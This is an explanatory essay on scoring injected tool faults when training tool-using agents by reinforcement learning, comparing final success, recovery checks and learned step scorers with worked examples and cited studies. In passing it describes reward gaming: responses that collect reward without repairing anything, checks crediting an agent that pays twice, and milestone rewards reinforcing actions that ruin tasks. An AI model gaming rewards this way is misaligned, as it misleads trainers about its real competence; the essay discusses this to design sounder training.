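# Scoring training faults by an agent's recovery steps instead of its final success

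## Why it is costly to find out which faults teach an agent something

A tool-using agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a flight search, reads the result, and picks the next call, repeating this until it stops. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks in a practice environment and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to success more likely. The agent's current behaviour is called its policy, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) defines as a map from everything the agent has observed and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. A rollout is one complete run on one task, and it ends with a pass-or-fail result called the final success.

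Tools usually work in practice environments, but deployed agents encounter tools that fail. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, with and without tool failures. The failures lowered the pass rate in 69 of the 70 pairings of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The obvious remedy is to deliberately inject failures, called faults, into the training environment as well. *PALADIN* (2025), an early version of this idea, added failures to recorded tool-use runs and had a stronger model write the recoveries, which produced over 50,000 runs for training. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead injects faults while the agent practises, in up to half of its rollouts, and makes them harder once the agent succeeds nearly as often with them as without. This kind of schedule, which determines what faults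 the agent meets and when, is called a fault curriculum.

### A payment that times out

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) uses a travel-booking agent to explain why an operator can learn little from a single successful run. Suppose a similar agent has a task that takes 40 steps. It finds a flight and holds a seat, and at step 5 it calls the payment tool, which times out. The remaining 35 steps are for booking a hotel and a transfer and filing the receipts. At the end, a program checks the records, and the rollout passes if the reservation is confirmed in the right name and everything else is in place.

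The timeout is an explicit fault, because the tool returns an error message and the agent only has to read it. In the silent version of the same fault, the payment tool returns a receipt for $310 when the fare was $240, and nothing marks it as wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 1,920 trials with both kinds of fault and found that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how well agents detect silent faults, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no fault.

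What the agent does just after step 5 offers three things to score, which together make up the recovery signals.

The first is whether the agent notices the fault, that is, whether it treats the timeout or the $310 receipt as a problem. This is a judgement about language. Kraishan had a model make it from the tool call, the result and the agent's next words, and the model agreed with a human coder on 85.9% of trials. Silent faults add a difficulty because, as *SSCBench* (2026) points out, later tool calls may reveal the true state before the error does harm, only afterwards, or never. An agent that saw the $240 fare at step 3 has reason to be suspicious at step 5, but if no tool ever showed it the fare, the policy is not to blame for failing to notice.

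The agent must then choose a sensible action. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen and colleagues sort the options into retrying the same path, switching to an equivalent tool, and giving up and escalating once nothing viable remains. A missing reply can mean that the action failed or that only the confirmation was lost, so the booking agent may pay twice if it retries at once. It should check the payment status first. Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) guard against the same hazard in robots in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, because a blind retry could repeat a physical movement. In *Bench2Robust*, however, a call that returns an explicit error never executes, so retrying it immediately is harmless. Whether an action is sensible therefore depends on how the engineer built the fault.

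The last signal is a repaired state, with one payment for the right amount attached to a live reservation. A program can check this against the environment's records without reading anything the agent wrote.

### Why a unanimous group teaches nothing

Which faults are worth training on depends on how the training algorithm learns from a rollout. In group-relative methods, which are common, the trainer runs the same task several times under the same policy, gives each rollout a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the booking agent encounters the timeout in eight rollouts and completes the trip in three. The average reward is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above average and each failure is 0.375 below. The update makes the actions in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

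If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group average and the update is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent and give the chance of one as p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the success rate and G the group size. They applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for one model, and found that 44% would have produced no update at a group size of eight, and 17% at 64. The problem also occurs with agents. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen and colleagues found that 38% of the training tasks produced no variation in reward without partial credit for unfinished tasks.

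The usual estimate of a fault's worth follows from this. Within one group whose average reward is m, the variance of the 0-or-1 rewards is m(1−m). *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives that this variance, averaged over many possible groups, is p(1−p)(G−1)/G. The factor (G−1)/G is the same for every task at a given group size, so dropping it leaves p(1−p), which is called the learnability. It is 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds and peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time.

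The variance sets the size of the update. Bay and Yearick prove that when the trainer only subtracts the average, the update for a mixed group equals that variance times the difference between the typical successful rollout and the typical failed one. Some methods also divide by the standard deviation, which makes the update grow with the square root of the variance. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a different derivation and gets a steeper power of p(1−p). *ThinkPrior* (2026) defines learnability slightly differently, as the chance that a group is mixed, which for eight rollouts is 0.992 at p = 0.5 and 0.337 at p = 0.05. All of these formulas would rank a list of faults in much the same order, because the p-dependent part of each peaks at p = 0.5 and falls on both sides.

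A trainer wants to know a fault's informativeness, meaning how much training on it would improve the current policy. Measuring that directly requires training on each candidate fault separately and testing the result. Learnability is used instead because it requires only a success rate. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), for example, use it in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* to choose which generated game levels an agent should practise on, and credit the idea to work from 2023. However, learnability indicates only how strongly training on a fault would change the policy, not whether the change would be useful.

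### The price of a success rate

The trainer has to estimate p, the agent's success rate under a fault, from rollouts. With n rollouts, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 8, that is 0.18, so an agent that succeeds despite the payment timeout half the time could easily show two or six successes in eight rollouts. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts of that one fault.

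Learnability is harder to estimate for hard faults. If the agent survives a fault 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9^8) that eight rollouts will include no successes. The estimated learnability is then zero and the fault looks useless, even though a rare success on it may be what the trainer wants to reinforce. A fault that the agent survives 90% of the time has the same 43% chance of producing eight successes, which also gives an estimate of zero.

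| True success rate | Learnability | Standard error with 8 rollouts | Chance that all 8 agree | Rollouts for a 95% chance of a mixed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1% | 6 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 6% | 9 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 43% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 66% | 59 |

A curriculum has many faults to choose from. *Bench2Robust* has nine kinds, six explicit and three silent. If each of the booking agent's 40 steps is a tool call that any of the nine could hit, one task offers 360 candidates. Running each one eight times takes 2,880 rollouts, or about 115,000 agent steps, and the resulting estimates of the success rate are still routinely off by up to 0.18. The estimates also go out of date, because they apply only to the current policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, warns that the range of tasks a model can still learn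 from shrinks as the model improves.

*Learning to Act under Noise* reduces the number of estimates needed by adjusting whole categories of noise instead of individual faults. It compares success with and without the noise, and raises the difficulty when the gap falls below 0.05. Each task gets 64 rollouts. Even if these are split equally between clean and noisy, the gap on a single task has a standard error of about 0.12 when success rates are near one half, which is far too large for that threshold. Averaging over a batch of 32 tasks reduces the error to roughly 0.02, which is small enough. But the average only measures the effect of tool noise in general, so the trainer can't use it to determine whether a timeout on the payment at step 5 teaches more than a stale hotel price at step 20.

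Generating rollouts also takes up much of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% or over 90% of a training step, depending on the workload, and reports 49% and 58% from its own measurements. The share can be higher for agents. In the household-task training runs of *Selective Rollout* (2026), with episodes of up to 30 steps and groups of eight, sampling took about 95% of the elapsed time, and a group whose rollouts all had the same outcome took as much computation to generate as an informative one. Collecting eight rollouts per task already takes eight times as much computation as collecting one. Larger groups would help with hard faults, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*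 (2026) judges methods that need them impractical at industrial rollout costs without special engineering.

Scores averaged over many tasks can also be noisy, even with several runs per task. In a recent measurement on robot-control agents, Yuan and colleagues ran one agent 50 times on each of 54 task variants, 2,700 episodes in all, and got an overall score of 34.59 on a scale of 0 to 100. They then drew smaller samples from this pool to see how much the score would vary with fewer runs. With six rollouts per variant, or 324 episodes, 95% of the samples scored between 30.65 and 38.51, a range of nearly eight points. The first six recorded rollouts of each variant gave 36.55. This score gives partial credit, so a pass-or-fail score should vary even more. Fresh rollouts would also vary slightly more, because these samples came from a fixed pool.

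Other kinds of agent also vary from run to run, and a good part of what looks like the effect of a fault is this variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. Each run covers 500 programming tasks, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). On one long office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, which the paper attributes to path dependence, in which an early choice changes everything that follows. Kraishan found that two runs of the same model on the same task, with no fault in either, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

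### Noise and the wrong target

An estimate's variance is how much it would change if the trainer repeated the measurement with fresh rollouts, and more rollouts reduce it. Its bias is the error that remains however many rollouts there are, because the trainer is measuring something other than what they want to know. Final success is an unbiased but high-variance estimate of p.

Final success can be a misleading guide to what a fault teaches. Suppose the booking agent handles the payment timeout perfectly every time, then gets each of the remaining 35 steps right with probability 0.98. It completes the trip 49% of the time, so the learnability is close to its maximum, yet the agent has nothing left to learn about payment timeouts. All the variation in its success comes from the hotel and the receipts. A comparison with fault-free rollouts would expose this, but it requires more rollouts.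 Chen and colleagues raise a related objection in *Bench2Robust*. When failures clear up at random, an agent that retries mindlessly can look robust, and one that acts sensibly can score badly because the failure happened to persist. They therefore fix in advance whether each failure can be solved by retrying, requires switching tools, or makes the task impossible.

A step-level signal, a score for one step or a short stretch of the rollout, avoids most of this noise. The agent's response to the timeout is visible by step 6 or 7, so the trainer can skip the other thirty-odd steps and keep chance events in them from affecting the score. Its weakness is bias. A check that rewards any retry gives a full score to an agent that pays twice. A check for whether the agent noticed the fault favours an agent that complains about every result. A high score for repairing the payment may also go to an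 agent that spends so many steps on the repair that it never finishes the trip.

How much bias a trainer can tolerate depends on how much compute is available. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. If a short run that stops soon after the fault uses a tenth of the compute of a full rollout, 80 short runs use as much as 8 full rollouts. At p = 0.5, using the short runs reduces the standard error from 0.18 to 0.06, and they give the better estimate of p as long as their bias is below about 0.17. With enough compute for 100 full rollouts or 1,000 short runs, the break-even bias is below 0.05. Short runs are therefore most useful when compute is scarce, and their bias matters more as compute increases. A bias that shifts all the scores equally doesn't affect the choice among faults, but one that varies between faults can, for instance by scoring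 explicit faults too high and missing silent ones.

The same trade-off arises outside fault training. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers repeatedly respond by using step-level signals. They also warn that if training and evaluation signals share the same assumptions about progress, the bias may go unnoticed. For fault curricula, the question is whether a step-level signal lowers the variance without adding too much bias.

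There are three main views on how a trainer should score faults. One is that it should score the recovery itself, with fixed checks on whether the agent noticed the fault, acted sensibly and repaired the state. Another is that a learned scorer is better, usually a process reward model, which is trained to rate each step of a rollout. The third is that only final success is reliable, so the trainer should run the rollouts needed to measure it, as in sampling for learnability, which ranks candidate environments by p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate.

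## The case for scoring the recovery itself

The case for scoring the recovery is that the later steps of a task add noise to final success. A trainer who wants to know what an agent learns from a fault should therefore measure the agent's behaviour soon after the fault.

### Splitting success into stages

To complete a task despite a fault, the agent has to notice the fault, respond sensibly, and then finish everything else. Its success rate is a product of three probabilities:

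P(success) = P(notice) × P(sensible action given noticing) × P(finish given repair)

If a sensible action always repairs the damage, the product of the first two factors is the repair rate, r. With q as the last factor, p = rq.

In a hypothetical example, an agent repairs fault A 90% of the time and fault B 50% of the time. After either repair, it completes the rest of the task 40% of the time, so its final success rates are 36% under A and 20% under B.

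If a trainer runs each fault n times, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of √((p_A(1−p_A) + p_B(1−p_B))/n). The true gap in final success equals two standard errors when n is 4(0.2304 + 0.16)/0.16², or about 61 rollouts of each fault. If the trainer scores the repair instead, the rates are 0.9 and 0.5, and n is 4(0.09 + 0.25)/0.4², or about 9. This standard is lenient, because when the true gap is two standard errors, the measured gap is smaller than that in about half of all experiments. An 80% chance of detecting the gap takes about 120 rollouts of each fault by final success and 17 by repair, so final success still needs about seven times as many.

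If the trainer also stops each rollout at step 7, once the repair is visible, nine rollouts take 63 agent steps, compared with 2,440 for 61 full rollouts of 40 steps.

The variance of final success has two parts: q²r(1−r), which comes from whether the agent made the repair, and rq(1−q), which comes from whether the rest of the task went well afterwards. For fault A these are 0.0144 and 0.216, so 94% of the variance comes from the rest of the task. For fault B the share is 75%. The rest of the task also shrinks the gap between the faults, from 0.40 in repair rate to 0.16 in final success. Both effects grow as q falls, so scoring the repair helps little when the agent nearly always finishes the task after a repair and helps a lot when it rarely does.

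| Chance of finishing after a repair | Final success under A and B | Rollouts of each fault, by final success | Rollouts of each fault, by repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 and 0.45 | 13 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 and 0.20 | 61 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 and 0.05 | 324 | 9 |

In the example, the two scores would also lead the trainer to pick different faults. Learnability based on final success, p(1−p), is 0.23 for A and 0.16 for B, so the trainer would pick A, even though the agent already repairs it nine times out of ten. Learnability based on repair, r(1−r), is 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B, so the trainer would pick B. More rollouts would not resolve this difference, because both rankings are correct for the separate quantities they are based on.

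The ranking by repair is the better guide to what a fault teaches about recovery, even if the trainer rewards only final success. Within a group of rollouts, the covariance between repairing the fault and completing the task is qr(1−r), which is 0.036 for A and 0.10 for B. When the trainer subtracts only the group average, this covariance determines how strongly the average update pushes the agent towards repairing the fault. Fault A's rollouts teach the agent more about hotels and receipts, but it could learn that from rollouts without a fault.

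Scoring the stages separately also shows what kind of training the agent needs. Final success looks the same for an agent that always notices the problem but picks a bad action half the time and one that notices half the time but then always acts well, since both have a 50% repair rate.

### Good repairs in failed rollouts

The noise that makes faults hard to compare also affects training. Under fault A, 54% of rollouts contain a good repair and then fail for some other reason. A trainer who rewards only final success makes those repairs less likely. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives this for tool calls made just after an execution failure. If the final answer is wrong, a recovery call that worked receives the same negative credit as every other call in the rollout. Repairs in the example still receive positive credit on average, because repaired rollouts succeed 40% of the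 time and the group average is 36%. But an advantage of 0.04 is hard to detect when the standard deviation of the reward is 0.48.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured how often such conflicts occur. They used GRPO, the standard group-relative method, to train a small model on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. At the peak, over 40% of the actions they compared received positive credit in one rollout and negative credit in another, even though the states were identical. Late in training, 39% of rollouts completed at least one subgoal but earned no reward.

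Their alternative method, BEACON, divides each rollout at milestones, which are visible changes such as picking up an object, and compares each segment only with segments from other rollouts that reached the same milestone. They prove that a segment's score then has almost no covariance with what happens later, provided that later events depend on the milestone state and not on how the agent reached it. On the longest tasks, success rose from 53.5% to 92.9%. When the researchers randomly dropped half of the milestones, average success fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, but this was still higher than GRPO's 72.8%. A repair check that misses some repairs could therefore still be useful.

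BEACON also keeps a term for final success. Without it, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, far below plain GRPO. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that milestone scores alone can reinforce actions that reach a subgoal but ruin the task later. On WebShop, a shopping task in which milestones match success more closely, success fell only from 75.6% to 67.9% without the term, still above GRPO's 56.8%. A trainer can avoid this problem by using recovery scores only to choose faults and continuing to reward final success, though a program that generates the faults might still learn to exploit the scores.

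### What the 61-to-9 comparison assumes

The example assumes that the trainer's check for repair is always correct. Random mistakes do little harm. If the check is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the agent made the repair, the measured repair rates become 0.82 and 0.50, and telling the faults apart takes 16 rollouts of each, still far below 61. Mistakes that affect one fault more than another are much worse. Suppose B is a silent fault, which agents notice less often, and the check wrongly passes 80% of the payments that the agent failed to repair. B's measured repair rate is then 0.90, the same as A's, and no number of rollouts will separate them.

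It also assumes that q is the same for both faults. If repairing A takes so many steps that the agent then finishes the task only 20% of the time, compared with 50% after repairing B, final success is 0.18 under A and 0.25 under B. A score that stops at the repair would miss that the agent is more likely to complete the task under B, even though it repairs A more often.

The product assumes that the agent can't succeed without noticing the fault, but the agent can when the wrong value doesn't matter. For example, an out-of-date hotel rating does no harm if the agent never uses it.

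Trainers can save time by starting the agent from a prepared state just before the fault, but this creates a further difficulty. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities already test long tasks this way, one milestone at a time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out how much such tests can establish about the whole task. Its guarantees require a "transport assumption" that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those from the states an agent reaches in real use. The tests cannot check this assumption.

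They also give an example in which multiplying the success rates of separately tested stages gives the wrong overall rate. If a hidden factor decides the whole attempt, an agent might pass each of two milestones half the time when tested separately and also pass both half the time, although multiplication predicts a quarter. For the booking agent, the hidden factor could be how easy the trip is, since an easy trip makes both the repair and the remaining steps more likely to succeed.

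Repair rates also go out of date as the agent trains because, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) stresses, any success probability measures difficulty for one particular agent. But repair rates take less work to measure again.

### Fixing the right response in advance

A fixed check needs a definition of the right response to each fault. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen and colleagues derive this definition from three scenarios set in advance. The retry scenario leaves the original tool usable. The switch scenario blocks one tool for the whole episode but leaves an equivalent one available. The impossible scenario blocks every useful tool, so the agent should stop and hand the case to a human.

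Random failures of nine types come on top of the scenario:

- The explicit types are timeouts, rate limits, server errors, authorization errors, garbled responses and schema drift, in which the tool rejects a call because its expected fields have changed.
- The silent types are missing data, out-of-date values, and numbers that are wrong by 10 to 25%.

Each call to an unblocked tool has a 26% chance of failing explicitly and a 14% chance of failing silently. An episode can have at most five random failures, with no more than two in a row on the same tool. Chen and colleagues describe this setup as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real tools fail.

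The reward depends on whether the agent completes the task:

- Completed: efficiency × repetition
- Not completed: 0.3 × (required actions matched ÷ total required actions) × repetition

Efficiency is 1 for up to 12 turns and falls by 0.02 for each extra turn, to a minimum of 0.3. Repetition is normally 1, but three identical calls reduce it to 0.5 and four or more reduce it to 0. An agent that completes a task in 20 turns scores 0.84, and one that fails after matching five of eight required actions scores about 0.19.

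Partial credit is meant for the 38% of training tasks where every rollout in a group would otherwise get the same reward. Suppose every rollout fails, but one completes two of eight actions and gives up at the first error, while another retries after an error and completes six. The first earns 0.075 and the second 0.225, so the update favours the rollout that recovered.

However, partial credit measures recovery only indirectly, because it tracks progress through the task, including actions taken before the fault. The repetition factor measures the agent's response more directly, but it can penalize a correct one. After two random failures in a row, the environment lets the next call to an unblocked tool through, but under the published settings a third identical call halves the reward.

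An agent gets no extra reward for correctly stopping in the impossible scenario. The underlying benchmarks can't mark an impossible task as passed, and Chen and colleagues chose not to add a separate reward because it might teach the agent to give up too early. The prompt includes instructions on when to stop. The share of episodes the agent handed to a human rose from 23.7% to 33.3% once training included impossible tasks, but nobody checked whether those decisions were correct, and the researchers don't claim that the agent learned when to stop.

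The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 937 retail customer-service tasks. During training, the prompt included a block of text they call Bayesian Tool Memory, which lists alternative tools, rules for retrying, and how often the agent recovered from each error in past episodes. They then tested the model on 402 other tasks, with and without this memory.

| Version of the model | No faults | Faults, standard tools | Faults, extra alternative tools |
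|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Original with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, memory removed | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training raised the pass rate under faults by 6.3 points on the standard tools and 6.9 with the alternatives, with no measurable loss on fault-free tasks. The standard deviations for these results were 1.2 to 2.3 points over five evaluations, but there was only one training run. The memory alone added 16.8 points on the standard tools. Under milder faults, with 95% of calls clean, training and memory together still added 9.0 points. The skill transferred weakly to other domains. Without the memory, the trained model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general function-calling benchmark.

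These results are good evidence that practice with controlled faults helps, but weaker evidence for scoring recovery, because no experiment changed only the reward. Ordinary GRPO left the model's performance under faults nearly unchanged, at 23.0% against 23.2% on the full set of tasks, but that version also lacked the memory.

The breakdown by fault type is more useful for choosing faults. With the memory in place, training added 12.5 points for schema drift, 10.5 for wrong numbers and 10.2 for authorization errors, but only 3.6 for server errors and 1.0 for garbled responses. A good ranking of faults would predict these differences, and learnability based on final success would have predicted them badly. Garbled responses had the highest learnability because the model with memory passed 36.8% of those episodes before training, the rate closest to one half, yet training helped least with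 them. Authorization errors had the lowest pass rate, 25.9%, and their gain was about ten times as large.

This comparison is suggestive at best. Each gain is the final pass rate minus the starting one, so a starting rate that was too high by chance would make the gain smaller. The model also trained on all the faults together, so what it learned from one may have helped with another.

### Restarting from the failed call

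A trainer can score recovery more directly by having the model make new attempts from the point of failure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, begin with ordinary GRPO, sampling eight attempts at each request. They collect the attempts with a badly formatted or incorrect tool call and attach an error message to each. For each failure, the model then makes several new attempts, starting from the conversation so far, the failed call and the error message. The trainer compares these attempts only with one another. Since they all start from the same history and error, the differences in their rewards come from how the model responds to the error.

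The exercises are also short, because Zhang and colleagues cut complete conversations into single decisions and kept 630 of them for training. The reward for a decision combines a format check, a length check and a correctness score. Half of the correctness score is for calling the right function, and the other half depends on how closely the function's arguments match a reference. This is very close to the recovery scoring supported by the stage-by-stage argument, which applies a fixed check to the next action and ignores the rest of the task.

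They tested the method on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where an agent handles a series of requests and can retry after an error. To find out how much of the benefit came from restarting, they also trained versions that always received the same generic error message.

| Model size | GRPO | Restarts with a generic message | Restarts with a specific message |
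|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 17.12% | 17.75% | 20.38% |
| 4 billion | 36.38% | 37.25% | 40.87% |
| 8 billion | 42.75% | 44.00% | 46.75% |

Restarting with a generic message accounts for a fifth to a third of the gain, and specific messages account for the rest. For incorrect calls, a separate 32-billion-parameter model that could see the right answer wrote the specific messages. Human annotators judged that 96 of 100 sampled messages did not give the answer away. Still, most of the improvement depends on feedback more helpful than many real tools provide. A payment timeout, for example, gives no hint about what to do next.

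Extra training doesn't fully explain the gains, because the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher with restarts than without them after the same number of updates (46.75% against 41.75% in one comparison, and 46.12% against 43.75% in another). On the retail tasks of TAU-Bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, the model scored 51.3%, compared with 39.1% when trained with GRPO. The method's lead over its best competitor on BFCL was smaller, at 1.87 points. If each of the four BFCL subsets has 200 conversations, as in the previous edition, a single score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the consistent improvement across three model sizes is more convincing than any one comparison.

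Zhang and colleagues also measured success after an error separately from success without one. For the 8-billion model, the rate of success after at least one error rose by 5.7 points on average, and the rate without any error rose by 1.75. Before this training, that model recovered from errors 17% to 23% of the time, depending on the subset, while Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model from 2025, did so 40% to 57% of the time. Their "recovery rate" is the chance of eventually completing the task after an error, so it corresponds to rq in the example and includes the noise from all later steps.

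The errors in this work also differ from injected faults. The model made a bad tool call and had to correct it, whereas in a payment timeout the call may have been correct. Learning to fix an argument won't necessarily teach an agent to check whether a payment went through.

### Rewarding the diagnosis as well as the fix

Structured reflection splits the response further, into a short diagnosis of what went wrong followed by a corrected call. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) train a model to do this in *Failure makes the agent stronger*. They built about 5,000 training examples from correct conversations by breaking one call in each: they swapped it with a later call, repeated it, changed the tool, or corrupted the arguments. A language model wrote the resulting error message, and two annotators spent 18 days editing the reference diagnoses.

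The reward scores the diagnosis, the corrected call and the final message separately. The diagnosis and the message each score between 0 and 1 by their similarity to the reference. The call scores 1 if the tool and all its arguments match the reference exactly, and 0 otherwise. The trainer takes a weighted average of these scores and reduces it if the response has missing or superfluous parts. Exact matching produces many zeros early in training, so when the total is close to zero, the trainer replaces it with a score for overall similarity to the reference text.

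Of the three methods, this one comes closest to scoring noticing and acting separately, but it adds the scores for the parts, even though the stages of success multiply. A model can therefore earn credit for a good diagnosis followed by a useless call. This makes it easier to learn from partly correct responses, but also easier to collect reward without repairing anything. The exact match has the opposite weakness, because it gives no credit for a different call that would have fixed the problem.

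Repair rates on Su and colleagues' own benchmark improved but remained low. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 0.7% to 4.7% of failures on the first try, and from 6.8% to 26.4% with five tries. Qwen3-4B's first-try rate rose from 9.6% to 14.9%. Llama reached 3.2% when trained on the example corrections without reinforcement learning, and 1.5% with instructions in the prompt. On the multi-turn part of an earlier edition of BFCL, accuracy rose by 2 to 4.5 points across three models. Su and colleagues did not test a version without the diagnosis score, so it is unclear how much that part of the reward contributed.

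### From training on recovery to ranking faults

All three methods train agents to recover, but none ranks faults by a recovery score. Su and colleagues break calls in four fixed ways. Zhang and colleagues train the model on its most recent errors, which keeps the exercises relevant to the current policy but doesn't identify which ones the model learns most from. Chen and colleagues keep the probabilities of their random failures fixed throughout training.

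Two parts of *Bench2Robust* come closest to scoring individual faults by recovery. Its curriculum has five phases in a fixed order, and some of the conditions for moving on concern recovery behaviour. For example, the agent has to switch tools more than 25% of the time before the share of switch scenarios increases. This condition determines when a whole category of faults becomes more common but doesn't compare individual faults. The tool memory stores an estimate of how often the agent recovers for each pair of tool and error type, which is the kind of table a ranking would need. But a recovery there means that the whole episode succeeded, and the estimates took three to five runs of each of the 937 training tasks.

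A trainer could combine these pieces by saving the environment just before each candidate fault, running the agent for a few steps, and ranking the faults by r(1−r). For the booking task's 360 candidates, nine three-step runs per candidate would take 9,720 agent steps, about a twelfth of the 115,000 needed for eight full rollouts per candidate. This count leaves out the computation needed to save and restore states. Zhang and colleagues could restart with little computation because their exercises are only text, but restarting a booking environment would also mean restoring its payments and reservations.

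Nine runs are enough to detect only large differences. Telling apart a fault that the agent repairs 90% of the time from one it repairs 80% of the time takes 100 runs of each, even with a perfect check for recovery. Scoring by final success would take 1,120 runs of each, assuming the same 40% chance of finishing after a repair. A trainer with a modest budget could therefore use recovery scores to set aside faults that the agent nearly always repairs, but not to rank the rest precisely.

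## The case for a learned scorer of steps

A fixed check covers only the responses its author thought of. That may be enough for the payment timeout, but the agent can respond to the $310 receipt for a $240 fare in more ways. It could cancel the payment and repeat it, ask the airline to refund $70, book through another seller, or tell the customer and wait for an answer. An exact match like the one Su and colleagues used would accept at most one of these. A check of the payment records would accept most of them eventually, but not at step 7, while the refund request is still open. The records also don't show whether the agent noticed the wrong amount, since the only evidence may be a passing remark about the fare.

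A rule can score even a simple repair as wrong. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to copy files into a backup folder with a tool that only works inside the current folder. The agent should change folders next, although this copies nothing. A copy command with full file paths matches the request, but it is wrong because the tool doesn't allow it.

A process reward model replaces the list of accepted responses with a model's judgement. It reads the task, the history and the latest step, and returns a number, and whoever trains it has to decide what that number should estimate.

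### What a step score estimates

At first, people labelled the steps. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had human raters judge the steps of mathematical solutions. The resulting dataset holds about 800,000 labelled steps from 75,000 solutions, according to Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*. In the simplest version, with two labels, the scorer estimates

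score(h, a) = P(a person labels step a as correct, given the history h)

Training minimises −[y log s + (1−y) log(1−s)], where s is the score and y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one.

Human labels at this scale are expensive, so later researchers let the model label its own steps. From the point just after a step, they run it to the end several times and record how often it succeeds. The scorer then learns to predict

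Q(s, a) = P(final success, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy)

If the booking agent checks the payment status after the timeout and three of eight continuations from that point complete the trip, the label for the check is 0.375, and nobody has to decide whether the check was sensible. But *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) notes that using such scores as rewards gained only 1–2% over scoring the final answer alone.

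Their explanation is that Q mixes the quality of a step with how promising the situation already was. In one of their examples, a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 outranks a step that raises it by 0.20, because the first starts from a better position. They propose scoring progress instead:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected success before the step, averaged over the actions the policy might take. This difference is the standard "advantage" of reinforcement learning.

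The continuations also don't have to come from the model being trained. Setlur and colleagues point out that rewarding progress under the agent's own policy gives exactly the same update as rewarding final success, so they measure progress under a second policy, the prover. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one fails from almost anywhere, so under either one the agent's good and bad steps score about the same. A prover of intermediate strength gives them different scores, and it may even be weaker than the agent. In mathematics, models trained with these rewards needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as models trained with a scorer of final answers, and ended over 6% more accurate.

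When a model writes a proof, nothing happens between steps, so the expected success after one step is also the expected success before the next. When an agent uses a tool, the tool replies between the agent's steps. A fault in that reply lowers the expected success without any action by the agent, so progress measures the agent's response to the fault but not the fault itself. To score the fault, the trainer needs the value of the state both before and after the tool's reply.

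### Expected success around a fault

With such values, a trainer can compute two quantities for each rollout:

- drop = V(if the tool had worked) − V(after the fault)
- regain = V(after the agent's response) − V(after the fault)

The drop measures how much damage the fault does, given how well the agent usually recovers. The regain measures whether this response was better or worse than usual.

In the earlier invented example, the agent repairs fault A 90% of the time and fault B 50% of the time, and finishes the trip 40% of the time after either repair. Suppose also that it finishes 40% of the time when the payment works, and never finishes if it leaves a fault unrepaired. Fault C, also invented, disables every way of paying.

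| Fault | Expected success after the fault | Drop | Regain after a repair | Regain after a failed response | Standard deviation of the regain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.04 | +0.04 | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.40 | none possible | 0 | 0 |

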